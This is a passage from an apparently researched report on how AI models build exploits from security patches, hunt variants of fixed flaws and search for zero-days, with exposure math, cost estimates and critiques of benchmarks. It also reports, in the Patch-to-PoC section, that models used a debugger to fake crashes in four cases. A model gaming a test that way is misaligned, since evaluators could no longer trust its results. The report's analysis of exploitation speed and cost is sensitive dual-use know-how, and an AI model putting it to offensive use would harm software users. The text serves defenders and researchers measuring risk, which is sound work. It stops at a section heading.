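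They also write that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Their results support a weaker claim. An afternoon was enough for most of the PoCs, but the exploits took up to 18 hours and covered fewer than half of the flaws. An attacker with only the public models, even without safeguards, would have had no Windows exploits. Companies have released newer models since June, so the Windows result may already be out of date.

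### What the patch's written explanation adds

The Anthropic tests gave every model the same information about a given flaw, so they can't show which parts of it helped. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the information for 100 Linux kernel flaws. The flaws came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so all of them are known to be usable in attacks.

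The model received the patch and its commit message, in which the developer briefly explains the change. It also had the source code from just before the fix, a virtual machine running that version and a debugger, which shows the state of a program as it runs. It had no internet access and up to 10 hours for each attempt. Pu and colleagues counted any kernel crash as a success, but for the stronger model they also checked by hand that each crash came from the right flaw. They rejected four cases in which a model had used the debugger to fake a crash.

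GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 47 at a medium setting. Codex Max cost about $4 and took 19 minutes per flaw on average, including failures. A second run reproduced 52 flaws, and further attempts on the failures raised the total to 64, where it leveled off. These models produced only PoCs, so the costs are not comparable with the $2,000 per exploit on Windows.

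Pu and colleagues then removed one kind of help at a time:

| Set-up | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Everything supplied | 56% | 47% |
| No commit message | 39% | 36% |
| No debugger | 55% | 47% |
| No specialised command-line tools | 46% | 50% |
| Simpler instructions | 50% | 46% |

The commit message made the largest difference. The stronger model produced a PoC for 23 flaws only when the message was present and for 6 only when it was absent. Between two identical runs of that model, 11 flaws yielded a PoC only in one run and 7 only in the other, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger imbalance. Removing the specialised tools lowered the stronger model's score by 10 points and raised the weaker one's by 3, but Pu and colleagues found neither change statistically significant.

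The effect of removing the message depended on what it contained. In 13 cases the message didn't acknowledge a flaw that anyone could trigger, and removing it left the stronger model's success rate unchanged. In 79 cases it acknowledged the flaw without explaining how to reproduce it, and removing it lowered the rate by 19 percentage points. Only eight messages gave concrete steps, too few to measure the effect well.

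Developers could therefore make this work somewhat harder by writing less about security fixes, but that would also make the code harder for everyone else to understand. The stronger model still reproduced 39% of the flaws from the code changes alone, which supports Ressler's advice to Chrome's developers not to bother disguising their fixes. A bland message may do more to keep an attacker from noticing a fix than to keep them from reproducing the flaw. The Linux study couldn't measure that, because the model was given the right patch.

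Some flaws remained hard to reproduce even with the patch. The stronger model reproduced only 7 of the 24 flaws that depended on race conditions, where two operations have to overlap at the right moment, compared with 49 of the other 76. It also did worse on flaws in which the kernel uses memory it has already released. To trigger one of those, the model must work out when each piece of memory is in use, which may not be clear from the lines the patch changed.

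A patch can even mislead a model. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that no set-up had reproduced but whose exploits had been publicly described. In eight, the model had got the cause wrong. In one case, the patch and its message both pointed to one kind of data object, and every version of the system tried to corrupt that object. The real exploit corrupted a related object that neither mentioned. Relying too heavily on the patch, which showed only where the flaw was repaired, kept the model searching in the wrong place.

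Memorised exploits don't seem to account for the results. The stronger model succeeded on 58.6% of flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52.4% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study also postdated the tested models' training data.

Pu and colleagues also compared their system with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that uses a patch to steer its search towards the changed code. On an older set of kernel flaws, the stronger model reproduced 57 of 85, taking 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. SyzDirect's developers had reported 42 of 100, averaging almost 12 hours. The two sets overlap but differ because 15 of the old kernels would no longer build or start, which can't explain such a large gap in speed.

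### How much a faster exploit raises exposure

Whether a faster exploit matters depends on how quickly people install the patch. Suppose that a patch comes out on day 0 and that half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every *h* days. After *s* days the fraction still unpatched is 2^(−s/h). If a working exploit arrives on day *t*, the average number of days for which a system is exposed to it is the sum of that fraction from day *t* onwards:

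exposed days per system = ∫ₜ^∞ 2^(−s/h) ds = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−t/h)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The table shows what happens when the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 30:

| Half-life of unpatched systems (*h*) | Exposed days, exploit on day 30 | Exposed days, exploit on day 1 | Ratio | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.004 | 3.4 | about 800 | 3.4 |
| 18 days | 8.2 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
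| 55 days | 54.4 | 78.4 | 1.4 | 24.0 |

An organization with a patching half-life of 3 days used to be almost safe from an exploit that took a month to write, because only about one in a thousand of its systems was still unpatched by then. An exploit written in one day removes most of that protection. An organization with a half-life of 55 days was already badly exposed, and the faster exploit raises its exposure by only 44%.

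In absolute terms, an earlier exploit still adds more exposure for the slow organization, 24 days per system compared with 3.4 for the fast one. But it can't add more than the 29 days between the two arrival dates, however slowly the organization patches. Increases in the number of exploits or attackers have no such limit. If attackers have working exploits for four times as many flaws, total exposure is four times as high at any patching speed. Slow patchers therefore have more to fear from exploits that are easy to produce in large numbers than from exploits that arrive early.

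The ratio of 800 shouldn't be taken literally, because a real fleet always has some systems that are patched slowly. Suppose that 95% of systems are patched with a half-life of 3 days and the other 5% with a half-life of 55 days. An earlier exploit then raises the average exposure from 2.7 to 7.2 days, a factor of about 2.6. The ratio is smaller because the slowly patched systems account for nearly all of the exposure to a late exploit, but most of the fleet is still far less safe when the exploit comes early.

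The formula also assumes that users can install the patch as soon as attackers can read it. For the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's study, the median gap between the public fix and the release was 19 days. If attackers had an exploit on day 1, every user would be exposed for 18 days before the patch was available. If users then installed it with a half-life of 3 days, the average exposure would be about 22 days per system, compared with about 8 hours for an exploit that arrived on day 30. Faster installation can't shorten the wait for a release, but Mozilla's recent move from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases does.

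### How quickly organizations install patches

The fast row of the table is realistic for well-managed Windows computers. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. The half-life would be about 2 days if 90% of devices had the patch working by day 7, and a little over 3 days if that took until day 11.

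Most organizations are slower. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion patching records from customers of Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software. The records cover flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack. In 2025, 35% of the affected systems were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. These figures fit a simple half-life of about 18 days for 2025 and 15 for 2024.

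Those half-lives understate how long systems stay unpatched. Abbasi measures from the listing, which can come well after the patch. About 9% of cases also seemed to have no prospect of repair in the near term, whereas an 18-day half-life implies that the unpatched share would drop below 9% after about nine weeks and keep falling.

Qualys supplied the same data to Verizon for its annual survey of security breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw from CISA's catalogue, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. A passage quoted by CyberScoop shows that the 43 days start when the organization detects the flaw. This figure can't serve as *h* because it measures the time to fix a flaw fully, rather than the time to patch half of the machines.

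Organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to Abbasi, but they still fell behind as the number of cases linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. That suggests the formula underestimates the exposure of slow patchers when exploits multiply. It treats *h* as fixed, but each additional flaw under attack adds to the queue and can lengthen *h* for the rest. Qualys sells automation as the answer, so its conclusion that extra staff can't close the gap deserves more caution than its case counts.

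### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The best-known figure for attackers' speed comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A reader might conclude that attackers now turn patches into exploits almost immediately.

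A negative time means the attack came before the patch, so the attacker couldn't have relied on patch diffing unless the fix appeared in public source code before its official release, as with Firefox. The mean is negative because Mandiant averages zero-days with n-days. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023 were zero-days and 41 were n-days.

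The published mean of −7 days is compatible with attackers turning patches into exploits at very different speeds. If 70% of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, as in 2023, and attackers used them an average of 14 days before the patch and the n-days an average of 10 days after it, the mean would be about −7. It would also be about −7 if the averages were 23 days before and 30 days after, though n-day attackers would then be taking three times as long.

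The mean also leaves out most of what happens after the patch, because it includes only the first exploitation of each flaw. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began using it after the patch came out in late July. The SharePoint attacks therefore count as zero-day exploitation in the average, even though more groups started after the patch than before it. All three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often that year started as zero-days.

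An earlier fall in Mandiant's figure is better evidence that n-day attacks became faster. The mean dropped from 44 days in 2020 and early 2021 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, while the ratio of n-days to zero-days barely changed, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. A larger share of zero-days therefore can't explain the drop, although zero-day attacks that began earlier could have contributed. The drop also happened before language models could do this work.

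Other organizations measure time to exploitation from the publication of the flaw's CVE entry. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a larger catalogue of exploited flaws than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%.

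The same data include a more relevant count for patch diffing, the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication. It was about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, while the total number of published flaws grew sharply. If attackers had begun mass-producing exploits from patches, this count should have risen. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, though, so the 2026 figure may still grow.

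Rapid7 (2026), another security company, gives a median of 5.0 days from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue, down from 8.5. VulnCheck's median for 2025 is much longer, at 120 days, because the catalogues contain different flaws. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026* that CISA added 245 flaws that year and VulnCheck added 884, many of them in less prominent products. A flaw that nobody attacks widely for months can enter VulnCheck's catalogue and raise its median without ever appearing in CISA's.

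No published average can therefore serve directly as *t* in the exposure formula. The useful measure would be the time from a readable patch to the first working exploit, counting only flaws that attackers had not already used. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit, which makes 30 days a reasonable starting point for the period before AI. The 1-day value comes from their own laboratory results and hasn't been established as normal attacker behaviour.

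### Signs of AI-built n-day exploits in real attacks

Incident reports show attackers using AI, but they provide little direct evidence about exploits built from patches. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. The examples in his summary include malware that queries a language model while it runs and a password stealer that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer, neither of which involves reading a patch.

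Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques. Most of the AI-assisted work on malware and tools involved methods that many existing programs already used, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare methods. According to TechTarget, the analysis was a collaboration with Anthropic, so its findings may not apply well to attackers who run models on their own machines. Its categories are also so broad that an exploit built overnight from a new patch could count as a familiar technique, because attackers have long broken in through known flaws.

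Published exploit code is also a poor guide. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025 and attributed much of the year's growth in exploits to AI-generated proof-of-concept code, some of which didn't work.

Investigators may also be unable to tell when AI was involved. Records of a break-in can show which flaw the attacker used and when, but an exploit written by a model can look the same as one written by a person. The clearest cases will probably come from AI companies that catch customers doing this work, or from conversations with a model found on an attacker's seized server. Without such evidence, a change could still show up in statistics if the number of flaws exploited within a few weeks of a patch rose well above its usual level. VulnCheck's count had not risen that far by mid-2026. Mandiant's and Verizon's figures cover 2025, before Anthropic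 announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

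## Seeded search and variants of fixed flaws

A patch can also lead an attacker to variants of the flaw that it didn't fix. The matching test is a seeded search, which gives the model a past flaw or code change as a starting point. Few published experiments test this directly, and some of the most useful evidence comes from tests built for other purposes.

### Why one flaw predicts others

Programmers often make the same mistake in several places, so an attacker who reads the fix for one instance knows what to look for in the rest of the code. For example, many programs use a special value, such as −1, to mean something other than an ordinary number. Every piece of code that handles the value has to allow for this, and programmers may forget to do so anywhere. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 zero-day in Chrome on Windows that came from a missing check for the special value −2. The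 flaw helped attackers escape the restricted process that handles web pages.

Incomplete patches are another source of variants. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere the program needs it. Vendors often block only the path used in the PoC or attack sample they received.

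Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine shows how much this can help an attacker. The engine sometimes lost track of objects that were still in use and released their memory. Microsoft patched one case in September 2019, but the PoC still worked on the patched version, so the company issued a second patch in November. By January 2020 attackers were using another case, and Stone shows that only small edits were needed to turn the old trigger into the new one. It was the fourth such flaw attackers had used in about two years. Google attributed all four to the same group, which reused its exploitation method each time.

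A patch can also contain the right check in the wrong place. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, gained a check for oversized images after a Project Zero researcher reported a flaw in one of its functions in 2014. By 2020 the same function had another flaw. It shortened the image's width and height to smaller numbers before checking them, so a huge image could pass as a small one. Attackers exploited this through Chrome, and the developers fixed it by moving the check earlier.

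Copied and shared code spreads a single mistake across many products. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, concluded with high confidence that two exploited flaws from 2023, one catalogued for Chrome and one for Apple's image-reading software, were the same bug, which also affected Firefox and Android. The flaw is identical in every product, so it isn't quite a variant, but attackers who see a fix in one product know to check every other product that contains the same code.

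Some attackers have better starting material than public fixes. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign they link to China that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. They warn that attackers could use this material to find new flaws in those companies' products.

### How many exploited zero-days were variants

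Project Zero began counting how many zero-days used in attacks were variants of earlier flaws, and Google's Threat Analysis Group later took over the work. Stone (2022) gives a provisional count for part of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives the full-year figures.

| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
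| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| 2022, full year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

In eight of the 17 cases from 2022, the earlier flaw was a zero-day that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. Defenders caught the attack and patched the flaw, and attackers returned with a similar one. Google's reviews of 2023 and 2025 don't report what share of zero-days were variants, so the 41% figure is several years old. Flaws still appear to cluster. Charrier and colleagues analysed a flaw in a Samsung image library that could be exploited under the same conditions as two zero-days from 2025, and note that researchers had recently found several more flaws in the same library.

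Google's researchers matched each zero-day to an earlier flaw by hand, using a broad definition of "variant". Two of the 17 cases from 2022 were old flaws that came back because later changes had undone the patch. One was a bug in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. If those two don't count as variants, the share for 2022 is 37%. Some of the matches for 2020 are also debatable. Stone doubts that attackers exploited the Firefox flaw on the list, and concedes that one of the two earlier flaws she matched to a Chrome zero-day is open to dispute.

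The rise from 25% to 41% could easily be due to chance, because the samples are so small. Google also offers several explanations that have little to do with attackers' habits, including that defenders had become better at recognizing variants and catching attacks that use them. The counts cover only detected attacks, and defenders probably look hardest at code that attackers have used before.

A high share of variants also doesn't prove that attackers started from the earlier flaws. They might have found both flaws independently, or already had the second one when the first became public. The Internet Explorer case is more convincing than most because one group kept using nearly the same code. An attacker deciding whether to study a new patch would want to know how often patches leave a variant that someone can find. Google's share doesn't measure this because it is calculated from successful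 attacks and leaves out patches that led to none.

Variants may also have a shorter useful life than other zero-days. Google reports that people increasingly find the same flaw independently, and suggests that published research gives many readers the same idea at once. A public patch would have the same effect, because it gives every attacker and defender who reads it the same clue.

### Big Sleep's search of SQLite

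In 2024 Google tried a seeded search with Big Sleep, an AI agent that was a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. The target was SQLite, a database engine that many other programs contain. According to Google Project Zero, the team collected recent commits (recorded changes to SQLite's source code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. The team gave the agent a commit's message and code changes and asked it to search the current version for related issues that the developers might not have fixed.

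The team chose this approach because open-ended research leaves a model with too many possibilities. A previous bug gives the model a concrete theory that a similar bug probably exists. The team had also seen attackers continue to exploit variants of patched flaws, and took this as a sign that fuzzing was missing these variants and that searching for them by hand was worth an attacker's time.

The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and found a flaw in how SQLite handles a field that normally contains a column number but sometimes contains −1. One function didn't allow for −1 and could write to memory just before the start of an array. The team thought the flaw was probably exploitable but didn't describe building an exploit. They reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

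The seed was a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries, and the agent suspected that related code still handled some query conditions incorrectly. It tried to adapt a test that came with the change, but the test needed a component that the agent's set-up lacked. While looking for a substitute, the agent switched to another kind of table and found this flaw in that table's code. The team calls the flaw only loosely related to the seed and adds that this often happens to human researchers too.

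The seed may therefore have done little more than direct the agent to a productive part of the program. A run without a seed might have found the same flaw or a different one. The team didn't report such a run, or how many commits they tried without success, so the experiment shows that a seeded search can work but not how much the seed helped.

The team also ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw, although a 64-core machine could do that much work in under two and a half hours. Earlier fuzzing by others had missed the flaw because OSS-Fuzz's build left out the extension that contained it, and another set-up had a copy of the function from before the mistake.

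AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, as the team acknowledges, because most random changes to a query make it invalid. They thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent, but they were judging a 2024 model, and models have improved a lot since then.

### Flaws that CyberGym's models found by accident

Models in CyberGym are supposed to reproduce one specified flaw, but they sometimes trigger another. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs, covering 60 projects, that crashed a program even after the target flaw was fixed. Grading that checks only for the target flaw counts all of them as failures.

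Wang and colleagues ran the 759 inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. They analysed these by hand, removed duplicates and found nine zero-days, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. To look for incomplete patches, they compared the crash reports with those from the original flaws and inspected the closest matches. They found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects, and one of these patches still affected the latest version. The paper's introduction gives 10 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches, but its total of 34 zero-days includes 25 from a separate search without hints, which leaves nine.

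The 18 incomplete patches are variants by definition, but the nine zero-days may not be. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether each one was related to the flaw in the task, and a model trying to break an image decoder may find an unrelated mistake.

The 18 incomplete patches found in 1,507 tasks amount to 1.2%, which is probably well below the real rate. The models weren't searching for incomplete patches, and the best of them could reproduce only about a fifth of the flaws they were told to find. Comparing crash reports also misses variants that crash in a different place. In Ding and Wu's later audit, GLM-5.3 produced 20 inputs that triggered the intended flaw and also crashed the repaired version, so the list of 18 is unlikely to be complete.

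The other 724 inputs no longer crashed the latest versions, presumably because developers had since changed the faulty code. Many of these inputs probably trigger the same few flaws, but an attacker who had studied the patches when they came out could have used some of these crashes. A test that uses only current software would miss them.

Wang and colleagues replaced the repaired version in the 18 affected tasks with a later one that fully fixes the flaw. This makes CyberGym a better test of reproduction, because a model no longer fails for triggering the right flaw. But it removes the clearest variants in the collection, which a test of variant hunting would need.

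### Code changes and whole codebases in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Some tasks supplied a code change, while others supplied the whole codebase. The competition also influenced the Big Sleep team's choice of SQLite, which they made after a competitor found a minor flaw there.

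A task that provides a code change resembles variant hunting if the change fixes an old flaw and the system must find a related one. If the organizers put the flaw in the change itself, the task is closer to reviewing new code, and the hint is much stronger because the system is given the code that contains the flaw. Attackers can review new code too. For example, anyone who had closely examined the 2017 change that introduced Copy Fail could have found the flaw years before Xint Code did.

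Whole-codebase tasks provide no seed. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes runs of one competitor's system, which received only the source code, without its change history. In a practice round on SQLite, the system found flaws the organizers had planted and others they hadn't. At least two of the unplanted flaws were security-critical, and SQLite's developers fixed them in August 2025. Both were in an extension that handles zip files, which also fits the idea that flaws cluster.

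A system without a seed thus found serious flaws in the same program that Big Sleep searched with a seed. The comparison is loose, because the two systems used different models about a year apart and found different flaws. But it is a reason to want a proper control before crediting the seed for Big Sleep's success.

Theori's system also wrote an incomplete patch for one of the SQLite flaws. Because the competition rewarded speed, the system wrote the patch before it had an input that triggered the flaw. When it later produced such an input, the patch proved inadequate and the system had to write another. AI-written patches can therefore leave variants behind too, especially if nobody tests them against a working PoC.

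Another unplanted flaw was in FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely. Its developers fixed the flaw after the organizers had copied the code and after the model's training data ended, so the system's copy still contained the flaw and the model couldn't have memorized it. The system had no seed, but a tool that inspects code without running it had flagged the exact line and the type of error. With that hint, the system took about 40 minutes and $4.25 to produce an input that triggered the flaw. Theori's fuzzing had never triggered it, despite many hours on many processor cores.

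### What a test of variant hunting would need

A fair test would use information that an attacker could have had before anyone discovered the variant. Testers would pair fixed flaws with variants discovered later. For each pair, they would give the model the fix and a version of the program that included it but still contained the variant. The model's training data would have to end before the variant became public, as in the FreeRDP case.

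Evaluators need to choose a version of the code that contains the flaw. Developers fixed the WebKit flaw in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, so a copy from 2014 would not contain it.

The model should get credit for any related flaw, not just the one the testers had in mind. But "related" is hard to define, because a strict definition might exclude the flaw Big Sleep found and a loose one could include almost any flaw in the same program. An unrelated zero-day is as useful to an attacker as a related one.

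A control without a seed largely avoids this problem. The same model searches the same programs with the same budget, but without the earlier fix. The testers count every new flaw in both conditions and calculate:

value of the seed = P(new flaw | seed) − P(new flaw | no seed)

P(new flaw | seed) is the chance that a seeded run finds at least one new flaw. Flaws the model would have found anyway appear in both terms and cancel out, so nobody has to decide which ones are related. Another control could give the model a recent change unrelated to security. This would show whether the model benefits from what the fix reveals about the old flaw or just from having somewhere to start.

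Suppose a model searched 200 programs in each condition, with these invented results:

| What the model receives | Programs with a new flaw found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The fix for an earlier flaw | 30 | 15% |
| An unrelated recent change | 22 | 11% |
| No seed | 20 | 10% |

The controls suggest that the model would have had about 20 of the 30 successes without the seed, that a place to start added two, and that the security information in the fix added eight. Reporting only the top row would attribute all 30 to the seed.

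Even these differences could be due to chance. An experiment would need almost 700 programs in each condition, or somewhat fewer if every condition used the same programs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 15%. Google's lists for 2020 and 2022 together contain only 23 variants, many in products such as Windows whose source code isn't public.

A test seeded only with fixed flaws that have known variants measures how well a model finds variants that exist. If the seeds are a random sample of security fixes, the result also depends on how often a fix leaves anything to find. Random sampling is closer to the position of an attacker who reads every new patch.

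None of the benchmarks discussed so far meets these conditions. CVE-Bench's hints and BountyBench's details are both about the flaw the model has to exploit, and CyberGym-E2E gives no information about any flaw. Big Sleep used seeds that predated the discovery and accepted a loosely related flaw, but its team published no control.

CyberGym could be adapted fairly easily. The testers would give the model the patch, ask for an input that crashes the repaired version, and repeat the runs without the patch. They would also restore the original repaired versions in the 18 tasks where the patch was incomplete. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks are enough to detect a modest effect. But most of the tasks are old, so the testers would have to check whether later flaws in the same programs appeared in the model's training data. The adapted test would still miss logic flaws.

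## Unguided search and the supply of zero-days

An attacker with no patch or earlier flaw to start from has to search the software for flaws. The danger a model adds through such searches depends on how many usable flaws it finds and what each one costs to find. A model that finds one zero-day after a year of expensive searching adds little danger compared with one that finds fifty in a weekend. The right measure is therefore yield, the number of distinct, previously unknown, exploitable flaws found per dollar in software worth attacking.

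A success rate on chosen targets, such as GPT-4.1's 3.5% at CyberGym's level 0, isn't enough to estimate the supply of zero-days from unguided search. It doesn't measure how often the model would succeed in programs that weren't chosen for their flaws, or whether an attacker would want what it found. It also leaves out the cost of checking the model's claims.

### A search of 431 current projects

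Wang and colleagues also ran an unguided search on the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, which together contain 1,748 programs that accept input for testing. They gave an agent called OpenHands the source code and instructed it to produce inputs that cause a crash. They ran it once with GPT-4.1 and once with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, then reviewed the crashes by hand.

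| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 56 |
| Distinct zero-days | 7 | 22 |
| Zero-days that the other model missed | 3 | 18 |
| Zero-days per 100 projects | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The campaign found 25 distinct zero-days, four of which both models found. Fewer than half of the crashes led to separate zero-days. A raw crash count is therefore a poor measure of the supply of zero-days, since several inputs can trigger the same flaw and some crashes may have other causes.

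GPT-4.1 found one new flaw for every 250 current programs, whereas at level 0 it triggered the target flaw in about one in 29 tasks. The difference lies in the programs. Every level 0 program contained at least one triggerable flaw, while many of the current programs may have contained none that the model could find. OSS-Fuzz had also been fuzzing the current projects, in some cases for years, and their developers had fixed what it found.

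### Which of the flaws an attacker could use

Most of the new flaws would have been of limited use to an attacker. Wang and colleagues sorted all 34 of their zero-days by type, including the nine that models had found by accident during the reproduction tests. Thirteen were null pointer dereferences, in which the program tries to use a memory address it never set. Eleven were stack overflows, for which they list runaway recursion, where code keeps calling itself, as a common cause. Flaws of both types usually let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it. Only two of the 34, an out-of-bounds write and a double free, corrupt memory in ways that attackers commonly exploit.

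The CyberGym benchmark has a different mix of flaws. Only 8 of its 1,507 tasks involve a null pointer dereference, compared with 13 of the 34 zero-days. A model's reproduction score therefore measures its skill on one mix of flaws, while its unguided search may mostly find a different, less valuable kind. However, a crash alone can be harmful when the target is a server that has to stay online.

A flaw also has to be reachable, meaning that an attacker's input can get to the faulty code during normal use. The programs in the campaign were built for fuzzing, so they pass their input straight to one part of a project. A real application might reject the same input earlier or never call that part. A sanitizer can't determine whether a flaw is reachable, so someone has to study how other software uses the code.

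The developers of the affected software are better placed to judge, and in early 2026 Mozilla did so for Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for already catalogued flaws in old versions of the browser. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have remembered some from its training data, so Anthropic switched to the current version. Within twenty minutes the model reported a memory flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

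Over two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. The search covered nearly 6,000 source files, or about 270 per vulnerability, and led to 112 bug reports.

According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), all 112 reports were true positives. Only 22 vulnerabilities came out of the same two weeks of work, 14 of them serious, because a report can describe a real bug that doesn't matter for security. An evaluator could truthfully announce any of these three counts, but a reader can learn much about attackers only from the last two. Even a high rating from Mozilla doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable, and Opus 4.6 built crude exploits for only two flaws.

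Mozilla's ratings make the Firefox figures unusually trustworthy. The April 2026 claims for Claude Mythos Preview were much larger and had less outside support. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of additional high-severity and critical flaws in open-source and commercial software. Contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of those reports and were within one level for 98%. If that held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues write, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws.

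The extrapolation is shaky. The 198 reports aren't a random sample of what the model found, because Anthropic's staff sort the findings first and send the most severe ones to the contractors, who were also working for Anthropic. When the post came out, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and a patch is the clearest public sign that someone outside the company accepted a report. The low share mostly reflects how long reporting and repair take, rather than whether the flaws are real, but it left outsiders with little to check.

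Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing cryptographic hashes of some unpublished reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document changes. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. The hash can't show in advance that the report is correct, or how many weaker findings Anthropic left out.

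False reports are also harder to catch for some kinds of flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer confirms them almost perfectly, and they had no false positives in their search of FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, including some in web applications and cryptographic libraries. Carlini and colleagues say that validating these is less certain, so the same accuracy shouldn't be assumed for logic flaws like Copy Fail.

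### What a search costs

Few published searches include their cost. The most detailed cost figures are for a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it about a thousand times for a total of just under $20,000. The most serious result, found in a run that cost less than $50, was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network.

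The $50 covers only the run that succeeded, and Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The whole search cost $20,000, which is the price of the 27-year-old flaw if it was the only result worth having. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, the average cost was $500 per finding, although the others were less serious and the post doesn't describe them individually. The price per flaw therefore varies by a factor of 400, depending on which runs and flaws one counts.

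A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several important flaws, three of which FFmpeg's developers fixed in version 8.1. One flaw had been in the video decoder for 16 years, although fuzzers had tested FFmpeg more thoroughly than almost any other software. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit.

CyberGym's reproduction tests cost about $2 per task with GPT-4.1. As a rough guess based on that price, one run on each of the 1,748 programs in its campaign would have cost about $3,500, or $500 per zero-day. This matches the OpenBSD average, but the flaws aren't equivalent, because many of CyberGym's projects are small libraries that nobody would pay to attack.

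Repeated runs tend to find the same flaws, so a search's yield depends on how the testers organize it as well as on the model. Anthropic had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate runs then each focused on a different file, starting with the most promising. Finally, another copy of the model reviewed each report and filtered out real but trivial problems. Each new flaw should still cost more to find as a search goes on, because the promising files come first.

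The published prices cover the use of the model and not the time of the people who check its reports. For the first Firefox flaw, three Anthropic researchers confirmed the result before the company reported it. By the time they had finished, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then told Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each case, which sped up the work by moving much of it to Mozilla. The cost that matters is:

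cost per usable flaw = (search cost + number of reports × cost of checking one) / usable flaws

Suppose two models each find 20 usable flaws in a search that costs $20,000, and checking each report costs $200. If the first model submits 40 reports and the second submits 400, each usable flaw costs $1,400 from the first and $5,000 from the second, but a benchmark that counted only usable flaws would rate the models as equal.

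Attackers can probably check reports with less effort than defenders, because attackers don't have to write up every flaw, persuade a maintainer that it is real or avoid wasting a volunteer's time. They can discard anything that looks difficult and stop once they have an exploit that works. A model that also writes exploits does much of this sorting for them, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real, reachable and serious.

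### How many flaws are left

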